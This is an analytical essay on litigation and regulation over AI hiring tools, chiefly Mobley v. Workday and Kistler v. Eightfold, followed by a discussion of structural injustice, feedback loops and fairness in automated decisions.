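Derek Mobley's case against Workday, a Californian company whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, is among the most closely watched American lawsuits about automated hiring. Mobley sued the vendor rather than a single employer, and a suit against one employer would have left the software in use at the others. The rulings so far concern who can be liable for a screening tool, which applicants can sue together and who has to hand over evidence, but no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

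### A vendor as the employers' agent

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017, that he met the requirements, and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. He inferred that software had made the decision.

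Workday replied that it only sells software. Federal law on employment discrimination covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* recounts that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show that Workday was any of these. She let Mobley revise it, and on 12 July 2024 she accepted his argument that Workday could be an agent. Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers. But it can be liable alongside employers if they delegate to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants.

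Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that, before ruling, Lin asked the parties about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of historically Black colleges. If vendors were never liable, and the employer didn't know what the tool did, perhaps nobody would be. But Lin also said that a spreadsheet's maker wouldn't become an employer's agent just because the employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignore the oldest. Workday's liability therefore depends on whether its tools take part in the decision or merely apply criteria that the employer chose.

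Workday responds in *Demystifying AI in Hiring* that its tools make no hiring decisions, compare only an applicant's qualifications with the job's requirements, and don't consider race, age or disability. If true, this is a good defence against a claim that the tools use race directly, but a weaker one against a claim of disparate impact, which can succeed even if a tool never uses race.

### What a rejected applicant must prove

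Mobley originally claimed intentional discrimination as well, but Lin dismissed that claim because knowing about a tool's effects is not the same as intending them, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Proving intent is the main difficulty in any disparate-treatment case. Applicants rarely have direct proof, so courts let them begin with indirect evidence, such as a less qualified person of another race getting the job. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its decision, and the applicant must show that this reason is a pretext. If the employer's reason is a low score, the applicant will need to find out what produced it.

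An applicant bringing a disparate-impact claim doesn't have to prove intent, but does have to prove that a particular practice caused a significant disparity between groups. Age claims are easier for employers to defend, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, instead of the usual business necessity.

At the start of a lawsuit, the allegations only need to be plausible. Lin found Mobley's plausible partly because of the number and timing of the rejections. How much the number shows depends on how often a qualified applicant normally gets past screening. If the chance is 10% each time and the decisions are independent, 100 rejections in a row are very unlikely, but if it is 2% they are not:

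0.90^100 ≈ 0.00003

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

Even the first figure wouldn't prove discrimination, because a shared tool that wrongly marked Mobley down for a missing skill would produce the same run of rejections. To win, he needs data on how the tools scored other people.

### Applicants over 40

American age-discrimination law lets workers sue together in a "collective", which each person must choose to join. On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed a collective of applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies the standard for this stage, which is close to plausibility, so it is not a finding that the tools disadvantage older people. Its immediate effect was that other applicants could receive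 notice of the case.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

The more important dispute was whether the applicants had enough in common. Workday argued that each employer decides whether to turn on its AI features, and that their effects could vary by employer. The pymetrics records support the second point, since the most serious racial disparities in them occurred in a minority of positions. Lin accepted that effects might vary, but held that whether the system disadvantages older applicants overall would still have the same answer for everyone in the collective. She left Workday free to show later that its system doesn't work in a unified way.

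Lin also left open what counts as a recommendation. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool rates how well an applicant matches a job as strong, good, fair or low. An applicant rated "low" could belong to the collective, but it is less clear whether one rated "good" could. In July 2025 she expanded the collective to include applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before.

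### Whether the tools use language models

The plaintiffs now challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting. Spotlight, from HiredScore, grades how well an application fits the job. Fetch, also from HiredScore, suggests past applicants and current employees for other openings.

Workday's *Candidate Skills Match* (2023), a guide for administrators, describes machine-learning algorithms that measure the similarity between two lists of skills. The description is broad, but the collective's claims begin two years before ChatGPT came out, so much of the case probably concerns older kinds of software. According to a release note by Workday (2026), Spotlight is known to have used a language model only since August 2026, and only for customers who ask for it.

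In this new version, the language model checks the résumé against each requirement separately and explains its conclusion. A candidate who meets all the basic requirements gets an A or B, while anyone else gets a C or D. Small errors could therefore add up. Suppose a job has five basic requirements, and the model correctly recognises that a qualified candidate meets each one 95% of the time for one group and 93% of the time for another. If the errors are independent, the shares of qualified candidates who get an A or B are:

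0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

0.93^5 ≈ 0.70

A difference of two points per requirement has become about eight points in the final grade. The explanations could help a recruiter catch such errors, but only if the recruiter looks at candidates with a C. Workday says the change improves accuracy and fairness, including for requirements that are "nuanced or non-numeric". These requirements also leave the most to the model's judgement.

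### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age-discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this on 6 March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the argument weak and guesses that Workday is mostly trying to narrow the issues so it can settle. But two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have accepted the argument, so a higher court could still end the age claims. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

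The March ruling also removed the disability claim of Jill Hughes, a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer. Bussing doubted that a screening tool could detect either condition. The plaintiffs then revised the claim to allege that tools can infer poor health from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. On 22 June 2026, Lin let the revised claim proceed. She has not yet decided whether Workday's tools make such inferences.

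The June ruling also allowed the claims under California's employment-discrimination law to proceed, although some plaintiffs live outside the state. Lin thought the claims were sufficiently connected to California because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California law can make an agent directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools in its own hiring, because the court had not given permission to add them. Workday told HR Dive that the suit's claims were false and that its customers keep full control of hiring.

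### Who holds the evidence

To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need scores, ages and outcomes for many applicants. Employers own that information, and Workday stores it. In 2025, Lin thought Workday could probably get access to it, because its contracts allow disclosure under a court order. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that this clause did not give Workday control of the data, so the plaintiffs couldn't make Workday produce it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the employers the plaintiffs had approached told them to ask Workday.

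Beeler also ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday tells the public it tests for bias, but Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. But she ordered Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools when it hires.

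The privilege exists because a company that expected to see every test result in court might stop testing. But it also lets a vendor publish favourable results and keep others private. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an audit by an outside firm, Secretariat, which found no evidence of disparate impact. The audit covered six months of applications from US residents for jobs at Workday itself around New York City, and only the five job profiles with the most applicants. It left out anyone who hadn't given their race or gender. Workday warns that results may differ elsewhere, so the audit is weak evidence about the other 11,500 organisations.

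The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly responsible for their lack of data. Workday gave them a customer list in October 2025, but by the following January they had not subpoenaed any of those customers for evidence. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin accepted evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could represent so many people without help from other lawyers.

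Employers who want to check a tool they have bought face the same problem on a smaller scale. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises them to negotiate a right to their own scoring data and to any bias tests before signing a contract.

### The position in December 2026

By September, the plaintiffs had asked Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, the age claims would continue as individual lawsuits, which few rejected applicants could afford.

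Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company contends there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also notes that the plaintiffs who submitted statements had applied to 112 employers that had a challenged feature switched on and nearly 500 that did not, and that they describe the same rejection or silence from both groups.

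That comparison is a good reason not to treat rejection as proof of a biased tool, but it isn't good evidence that the tools are fair, because most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications at the 112 employers. That test is impossible for now because the applicants' ages are missing, although graduation dates could sometimes be used to estimate them.

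### Kistler v. Eightfold

In another lawsuit, filed in January 2026, Erin Kistler and a second applicant are seeking access to scores without first having to prove discrimination. They sued Eightfold, a vendor whose software rates how well a person matches a job. Eightfold describes a score from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Its *AI-powered talent matching* states that the scoring combines several techniques and doesn't rely only on language models.

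The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Congress wrote it to regulate companies that compile files on people and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers. An employer that uses such a report must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy so that the person can correct mistakes. Kistler argues that Eightfold's scores are reports of this kind and that applicants received none of these protections.

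The case against Eightfold depends heavily on where the company gets its information. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold adds data from outside sources to what applicants submit, which would make it resemble a credit bureau. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data from candidates and its customers. If it evaluates only the résumé an applicant sent, its score looks more like part of the employer's own review.

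Winning the case might not give everyone a right to see their score. The act lets people request their file from a reporting company, but the company doesn't have to include "risk scores or predictors". The employer's duty to provide a copy of the report before rejecting someone may therefore be more useful. An applicant couldn't tell from a single score of 2.5 whether her age had lowered it. But if thousands of applicants had their scores, they could pool them and look for differences between groups, which is the evidence Mobley's lawyers lack.

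### Rules that would shift the burden

Several governments have passed rules that make employers or vendors test a tool, keep records or explain a decision without waiting for a lawsuit:

| Rule | Main duties for hiring tools | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly independent audit, published results and notice to applicants | Enforced since July 2023 |
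| California's civil-rights regulations | Keep data from automated systems for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California's privacy regulations | Tell people about the tool and, on request, how it reached a decision | Employers must comply from January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI act | Tell people about the tool and explain unfavourable decisions | A narrower version replaced the 2024 act and starts in January 2027 |
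| EU AI Act | Check training data for bias, keep logs and provide human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 for hiring tools |

Local Law 144 has been in force longest, and employers' compliance seems poor. For a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found audits on 18 and notices to applicants on 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace a human decision or substantially assist it. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do this, so one with an unflattering audit can decide that its recruiters have enough discretion to put the tool outside the law.

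*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) notes that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the city has rarely looked for violations. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

The law is limited even when employers obey it. Audits must report selection-rate ratios by sex and race, but not by age or disability, and the law doesn't ban a tool however low its ratios are. Workday and Eightfold also avoid conceding that the law covers their tools. Workday published the Spotlight audit without saying whether it does, and Eightfold doesn't say on the page describing its score.

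California's civil-rights regulations make it harder for an employer to lose the data before a case reaches court, and they treat evidence of bias testing, or a lack of it, as relevant to the employer's defence. But stored records, unlike a published audit, don't help an applicant who never sues.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Its replacement drops that general duty and relies more on informing people, so the applicant again has to discover the discrimination and act on it.

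The EU's duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply later, from August 2028. Applicants in Europe already have some rights to information under data-protection law. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The reasoning resembles Lin's in that a company that supplies a score can share responsibility for the decision. In 2025, the court added that a person can demand a clear explanation of how such a system used their data.

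### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable. The government changed course in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. The EEOC then decided to close its remaining complaints based solely on disparate impact by the end of September. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued its opinion against the federal hiring guidelines.

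The government's main reason is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to discriminate. An employer that fears a lawsuit over its selection rates might hire by race to even them out, and so reject people who would otherwise have got the job. This danger is real, especially when a company can easily adjust a score. But the law already lets employers keep a test that produces unequal results if it is job-related and necessary, so they don't have to use quotas to avoid liability.

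Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, so Mobley's case continues, but the government's withdrawal makes evidence harder to get. The EEOC can demand records from employers while it investigates a complaint. Mobley's lawyers have spent more than a year trying to get such records, and applicants without a well-funded lawyer are unlikely to get that far.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he criticised Colorado's act and argued that a ban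 on algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false results. This argument is incomplete, because rejecting someone can be unlawful even when it is based on a model's accurate prediction that employers will be prejudiced against them.

### Would favouring minority names be unlawful?

Many models favour Black and female names in simulated hiring. An employer that knowingly used such a preference would probably be breaking federal law. Title VII protects White people and men too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously held that they don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. The Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans, but unlike a preference that a model picked up in training, those were deliberate, temporary responses to a marked imbalance in a particular workforce.

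The outcome is less clear if the employer doesn't know. A rejected White applicant would have to prove intentional discrimination, and Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intent because he had alleged no facts that made it plausible. Courts have not settled whether a model's use of race counts as the employer's intent, though one could argue that a decision based on a name is disparate treatment whoever or whatever makes it. A disparate-impact claim would also be difficult, because gaps of one to three percentage points usually pass the four-fifths rule. The applicant would face the same lack of data as Mobley.

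Employers also have to be careful about how they correct a model's bias. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited them from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, because of race or sex. If a court treated a résumé score as a test, adding two points to every Black applicant's score would be hard to defend. Removing information about race from the model's calculations, as Karvonen and Marks did, should be safer because it applies the same procedure to everyone.

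Federal law treats age and disability differently from race. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars claims that someone was discriminated against for not having a disability. Federal law would therefore let an employer correct a model's penalty against disabled applicants by giving them an advantage, which the employer couldn't safely do for race.

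## The argument that automated decisions entrench the powerful, and the replies

A court can decide whether Workday's tools disadvantaged applicants over 40. It can't easily deal with the broader complaint that automated decisions, taken together, keep power with the people who already have it. This is the claim of entrenchment, meaning that a decision system preserves or widens an existing difference in power. Different critics have argued for different parts of it, and the parts fit together like this:

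1. Language systems treat the speech and norms of dominant groups as standard, as Blodgett and colleagues argue.
2. Institutions adopt automated systems to serve their own aims. Kalluri (2020), in *Don’t ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, objects that AI research mostly helps decision makers.
3. The people whom a system judges can rarely see or contest the judgement. Virginia Eubanks documented this in American public services in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018).
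4. The results shape later decisions. Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, warns that systems built on patterns from the past repeat past inequalities.
5. Existing advantages therefore persist or grow, even if nobody intends it. The philosopher Iris Marion Young called this kind of outcome structural injustice, which she defines in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005).

### Whose norms and whose aims

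Blodgett and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a story that the sociologist Ruha Benjamin published in 2019. An Apple employee working on the Siri voice assistant's recognition of Australian, Singaporean and Indian English asked his boss about African American English (AAE). The boss replied that Apple products were for the "premium market". This is a second-hand account of one conversation, but it shows how an ordinary business decision can build on an older injustice. Past policies kept many Black Americans from building wealth, so a company that designs for its richest customers will tend to serve AAE speakers worse.

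The premise that language models disadvantage marginalised groups holds better in current models for ways of speaking than for stated identity. All 19 models Törnberg tested judged texts in African American English (AAE) less professional, while many models favour Black names.

Kalluri complains that researchers concentrate on giving decision makers accurate information and do little for the people the data describe. An accurate prediction can suit an institution and still fail those people. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted health costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

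But an institution's aims don't always conflict with those of the people it judges. Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to save money and spare applicants from debt.

Eubanks's main example for the third premise is Indiana, which automated much of its welfare system in 2006. The state denied about a million applications in three years, often for "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missing signature or a mistake by the state's own contractor. Denial notices often didn't explain what had gone wrong. In other cases, people don't know that a system is involved. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctors use a language model to write clinical notes.

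### Injustice without a culprit

According to Young, structural injustice exists when many people and institutions, each pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, together put large groups under threat of domination or keep them from developing and using their abilities. The same process gives others power or plenty. Her example is the clothing industry. The retailer J.C. Penney bought from over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and garment workers' wages were often less than 6% of the retail price. A factory manager could say, sometimes truthfully, that competitors would undercut a factory that paid more.

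Automated hiring involves a similar chain. Annotators follow a client's instructions, a developer trains the model, a vendor builds a product on it, an employer buys the product to save time, and a recruiter reads the top of the list. A rejected applicant may not be able to find anyone in this chain who did something clearly wrong.

Young distinguishes two ideas of responsibility. Under the liability model, whoever caused a particular harm is responsible for it and can be punished or made to pay. Mobley's lawsuit depends on this model, in which ordinary business practice counts as the acceptable background. Under Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they are not to blame. She wanted to keep both models because some of the people who contribute do commit identifiable wrongs.

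Because a duty that everyone shares is easy to ignore, the philosopher Maeve McKeown distinguishes three kinds of injustice: those that nobody can fix, avoidable ones that powerful agents could fix but don't, and deliberate ones that powerful agents maintain for their own gain. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies this distinction to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and classes the injustices it finds in them as avoidable.

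### Learning only from the people hired

The fourth premise is the one that would make a disadvantage last. Suppose 60% of the people an employer could hire from either of two groups would do well in the job. The employer doesn't know this. It estimates each group's success rate from its own past hires, and recruits only from groups with an estimate of at least 50%. It has hired 100 people from the larger group, of whom 60 did well, and five from the smaller group, of whom two did well:

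60 / 100 = 60%

2 / 5 = 40%

The employer now stops hiring from the smaller group, so it gets no new evidence to correct its estimate of 40%. An estimate that is too high is easier to correct. If four of the five had done well, the employer would have kept hiring from the group and seen the rate fall from 80% towards 60%.

Small groups are more exposed to this, even when the employer isn't prejudiced, because small samples vary more. Even with a true success rate of 60%, fewer than half of five hires will do well about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for 100 hires.

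To escape the loop, the employer has to hire people it expects to do badly. Suppose it takes on another 20 people from the smaller group and 12 of them do well:

(2 + 12) / (5 + 20) = 56%

The group is now above the cutoff. But if its true success rate had been 40%, the trial would have cost the employer four good hires on average:

20 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 4

An employer that cares only about this year's results won't take that risk. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) analyse a more general model of such short-sighted firms. They find that minority workers can remain underestimated indefinitely, and that even a slight imbalance in group size often causes this. They propose temporary remedies that can end once employers have enough data. These include a hiring subsidy and the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams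 to interview minority candidates for senior jobs.

*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models a different feedback loop, in which people prefer candidates like themselves and each new hire changes who chooses the next one. Its nearly optimal policy is to hire from each group in turn until the employer has learned enough about all of them. The model assumes that everyone ever hired is part of the hiring committee, which is not true of any real company.

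### Where researchers have found such loops

These two studies are mathematical models, but Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used real records of applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They found that a standard screening algorithm, which learns from past outcomes and picks whoever looks best, would select far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Their own algorithm gives less familiar applicants what MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus".

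Suppose one applicant has an estimated 60% chance of success, give or take two points, and another has a 55% chance, give or take ten. A standard algorithm picks the first, while an exploring one compares the top of each range, 62% and 65%, and picks the second. Li and colleagues point out that the usual worry about trading quality for diversity assumes firms can already predict quality perfectly.

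This evidence concerns real applicants but comes from past records rather than from a firm that let an algorithm choose year after year. Some of the best evidence of a loop in a working company concerns human managers. Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente (2017) found that minority cashiers in a French supermarket chain performed worse on days they worked under more biased managers. A manager who looked only at the cashiers' results might conclude that the bias was justified.

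Policing could have the same kind of feedback loop as the Dutch benefit checks, because police record more crime where they patrol more. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) also used a simulation, based on drug records from Oakland, California. In it, a predictive algorithm repeatedly sent officers to neighbourhoods that already had many recorded drug offences, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly.

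A general-purpose language model doesn't normally learn from one employer's hires, so the hiring loop may not apply to it. The loop applies more clearly to a vendor like pymetrics, which trained each client's model on the client's current employees, a group that includes nobody the client had turned away. Language models could have a slower loop of their own, because later models train on text that earlier ones generated. Deas and colleagues found AAE text that looked machine-written in a training corpus, so such text does get in, but this doesn't show that decisions about AAE speakers get worse as a result.

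### Why equal error rates would not settle the matter

A developer could respond to all this by making a system equally accurate for every group. Critics reply that this leaves out who is subject to the system in the first place. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 10% of honest benefit claimants, whatever their ethnicity, and that 30% of honest people in one ethnic group claim benefits, compared with 10% in another. The shares of all honest people who face a needless investigation are:

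0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

The error rates are equal, but honest people in the first group are three times as likely to be investigated. Relatedly, Birhane asks whether a supposedly bias-free tool is still used to punish and watch people. She also argues that "correcting" a bias assumes one correct description of the world, which is often just the status quo. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) draws on Young's work to reach a similar conclusion, that research on algorithmic fairness, as currently framed, leaves out structural injustice.

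In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) try to explain why a system can still seem unfair once error rates are equal. They compare two imaginary police systems. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other responds to reported crimes using cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where more innocent people then get stopped. Even if the police adjusted the first system until it made as many mistakes as the second, many people would still find the first less fair.

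The existing theories they examine don't account for this. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, for example, objects to decisions that compound an earlier injustice. But the cameras also compound an earlier injustice, since segregation and poverty helped produce the crimes they record.

Loi and colleagues propose testing evidence by asking whether it would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who committed a crime. Past crime records would mostly lose their value, because without segregation and disinvestment crime would probably be spread more evenly. But records from a district full of bars would pass the test, since crowds and alcohol would still lead to fights. When evidence fails the test, they call for more caution in using it to punish people. They treat supportive uses separately, such as redesigning a street to make crime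 harder.

The test addresses only some of the critics' worries about entrenchment. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of a minority because discrimination has left them with lower incomes and weaker credit histories. These would probably still predict missed payments in a just society, so the algorithm could pass the test and still widen the racial wealth gap. The test is also hard to apply when people disagree about what a just society would look like. Smart Check used the number of addresses on an applicant's file, and it isn't obvious whether frequent moves would still predict mistakes if everyone had decent housing.

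### Refusal or repair

If equal accuracy isn't enough, one response is to not use the system. Kalluri wants people to have ways to investigate, contest, influence or dismantle AI. Blodgett and colleagues relay the criticism that technical fixes presuppose that a system should exist and leave decisions about it with technologists. Birhane would start with the people a system harms most and ask what the system is for and who benefits, before anyone tries to make its data more representative.

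Some philosophers object to the absence of a human decision. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that relying on algorithms is procedurally unjust where there is structural injustice, because algorithms alone can't determine well enough which cases are relevantly alike. A blind applicant's low score on an inaccessible test, for example, doesn't mean what other people's scores mean. Their argument supports using human judgement alongside a model more than it supports a ban.

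*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that some decisions would be unjust if a machine made them, even if human experts agreed with the result, because respect for a person's dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. The argument concerns fundamental interests, especially life and liberty, so it is strong for prison sentences and much weaker for shortlisting payroll clerks. A human signature is not enough to meet the requirement, since an official who always follows the score hardly owns the decision.

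Rejecting an automated system always leaves some other way of making the decisions. In Amsterdam, caseworkers took over again from Smart Check. This doesn't refute the Participation Council's objection to scoring people for suspicion, but a campaigner who wants fewer needless investigations would also have to change how caseworkers make decisions.

### Is it always wrong to widen a gap?

Muralidharan and colleagues deny that a system is wrong just because it contributes to an unjust inequality. In their main example, trained staff detect 90% of people with a serious eye disease. An algorithm would detect 97% of those in one ethnic group and 100% of everyone else. For every 1,000 people in the first group who have the disease:

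970 − 900 = 70 more people get a referral

The gap between the groups grows from zero to 30 per 1,000, but even the group the algorithm serves less well is better off than before. Someone who cares most about the worst off could accept the algorithm while asking the developer to keep improving it. If the algorithm detected only 89% in the first group, its members would be worse off than now, and the algorithm would be objectionable under every major theory of justice the paper considers.

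They also argue that someone can contribute to an injustice without acting wrongly, as a family might by selling its house at a price affected by other people's racism. So they think regulators and activists should call an algorithm biased only if nobody could reasonably deny that using it is wrong. Otherwise, they say, the accusation imposes one controversial view of justice on everybody.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats every unequal result as wrongdoing. It is less effective against Young's argument, because she agrees that participants may be blameless but still thinks they should help change the process. The standard is also one-sided, because an institution that scores people exercises power over them too, and one could equally ask it to justify the scoring to everyone it affects.

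The eye example doesn't apply to hiring either. Referring one patient needn't take anything from another, but a firm with ten interviews to offer can interview only ten people. If a tool described every applicant's skills better, and dominant-group applicants' skills better still, marginalised applicants would get fewer interviews.

### Detecting and correcting discrimination

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein dispute the third premise in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), arguing that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager may not know why she rejected someone, and nobody can rerun her decision with a different name on the résumé. Investigators can rerun an algorithm thousands of times with such changes, and can also check which data it learned from and what outcome it was built to predict.

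With access to the health-care algorithm's scores and the patients' records, Obermeyer and colleagues traced its bias to the choice to predict cost. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. It would be hard to find and fix a similar bias in the decisions of thousands of doctors.

Newer methods also catch unfair rules that a correspondence audit misses, such as the rule against career gaps. Suppose gaps don't predict performance, and the rule leads a firm to interview 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. An analyst who compares only men and women with the same gaps will find no difference and clear the firm. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) instead compares people who are similarly qualified, which would reveal the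 ten-point difference whether a manager or a model made the decisions. The analyst still needs a good estimate of who is qualified, which is hard to get if the firm has never hired anyone with a career gap and so has no record of how such people perform.

Kleinberg and his co-authors say this holds only if the law makes firms keep the relevant records and let others examine them. Mobley's case illustrates the problem, since his lawyers still don't have the applicants' ages. An algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect only for people who have the data, so without a right of access the third premise still holds.

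Human decision-makers may also be worse. In hiring experiments, employers have penalised disabled applicants far more than language models have. In a study of bail decisions in New York City, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% without raising crime, and could also reduce racial disparities. These estimates came from a simulation that assumed judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations. An opponent of pre-trial detention could welcome the lower number and still object to the tool's purpose.

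Another advantage of a shared model is that a developer can correct it once for everyone who uses it. An error in such a model can exclude people across a whole market, and a correction would spread just as widely if it worked. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated racial gaps in four models, but Kondapally and colleagues had mixed results when they trained a model to treat AAE and mainstream English alike.

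### Cheap advice

Unlike a fraud score, a language model is also available to the people being judged. Someone who gets a confusing benefits letter can ask a chatbot to explain it and draft an appeal. This is close to the help for ordinary people that Kalluri found missing in 2020, and it should matter most to those who can't afford a lawyer.

For such a person, the fair comparison is often with no advice at all, as in the eye example. A chatbot that serves AAE speakers slightly worse than others could still leave them much better off. Most of the tests of medical advice compare groups with each other, so they can't show whether a group is better off than it would be without the advice. But bad advice can be worse than none, for example if it leads someone to skip a cancer screening.

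Developers could even design algorithms to work better for disadvantaged groups. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* defends doing this in medicine, provided that the final decisions clinicians make with the algorithms' help are fair.

Being able to use a chatbot doesn't give people control over it. Ziems and colleagues note that users can personalise a model to some extent but have little influence over its design. A benefits agency still decides each claim, and it can use the same technology to write its refusals.

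### Who chooses which groups to correct for

The audits of names count against a simple version of the entrenchment argument, because they show that existing disadvantages don't have to carry over into a model's decisions. But they are consistent with a narrower claim about power. If Törnberg is right that developers mainly correct the biases that auditors check, a handful of companies decide which groups benefit by choosing what to test and fix. They are more likely to test for bias against groups with well-known campaigns than against speakers of Bavarian or applicants with Dalit surnames. The companies could add these neglected groups to their standard tests fairly cheaply, so the omission is avoidable in McKeown's sense.

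Birhane thinks the people most affected are best placed to recognise harm, so developers could ask them what to test. Asking is a modest step because the advice need not be followed. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council and then went ahead against its advice. Shifting power would require giving affected groups some right to demand a test, see the results or block a system's use.
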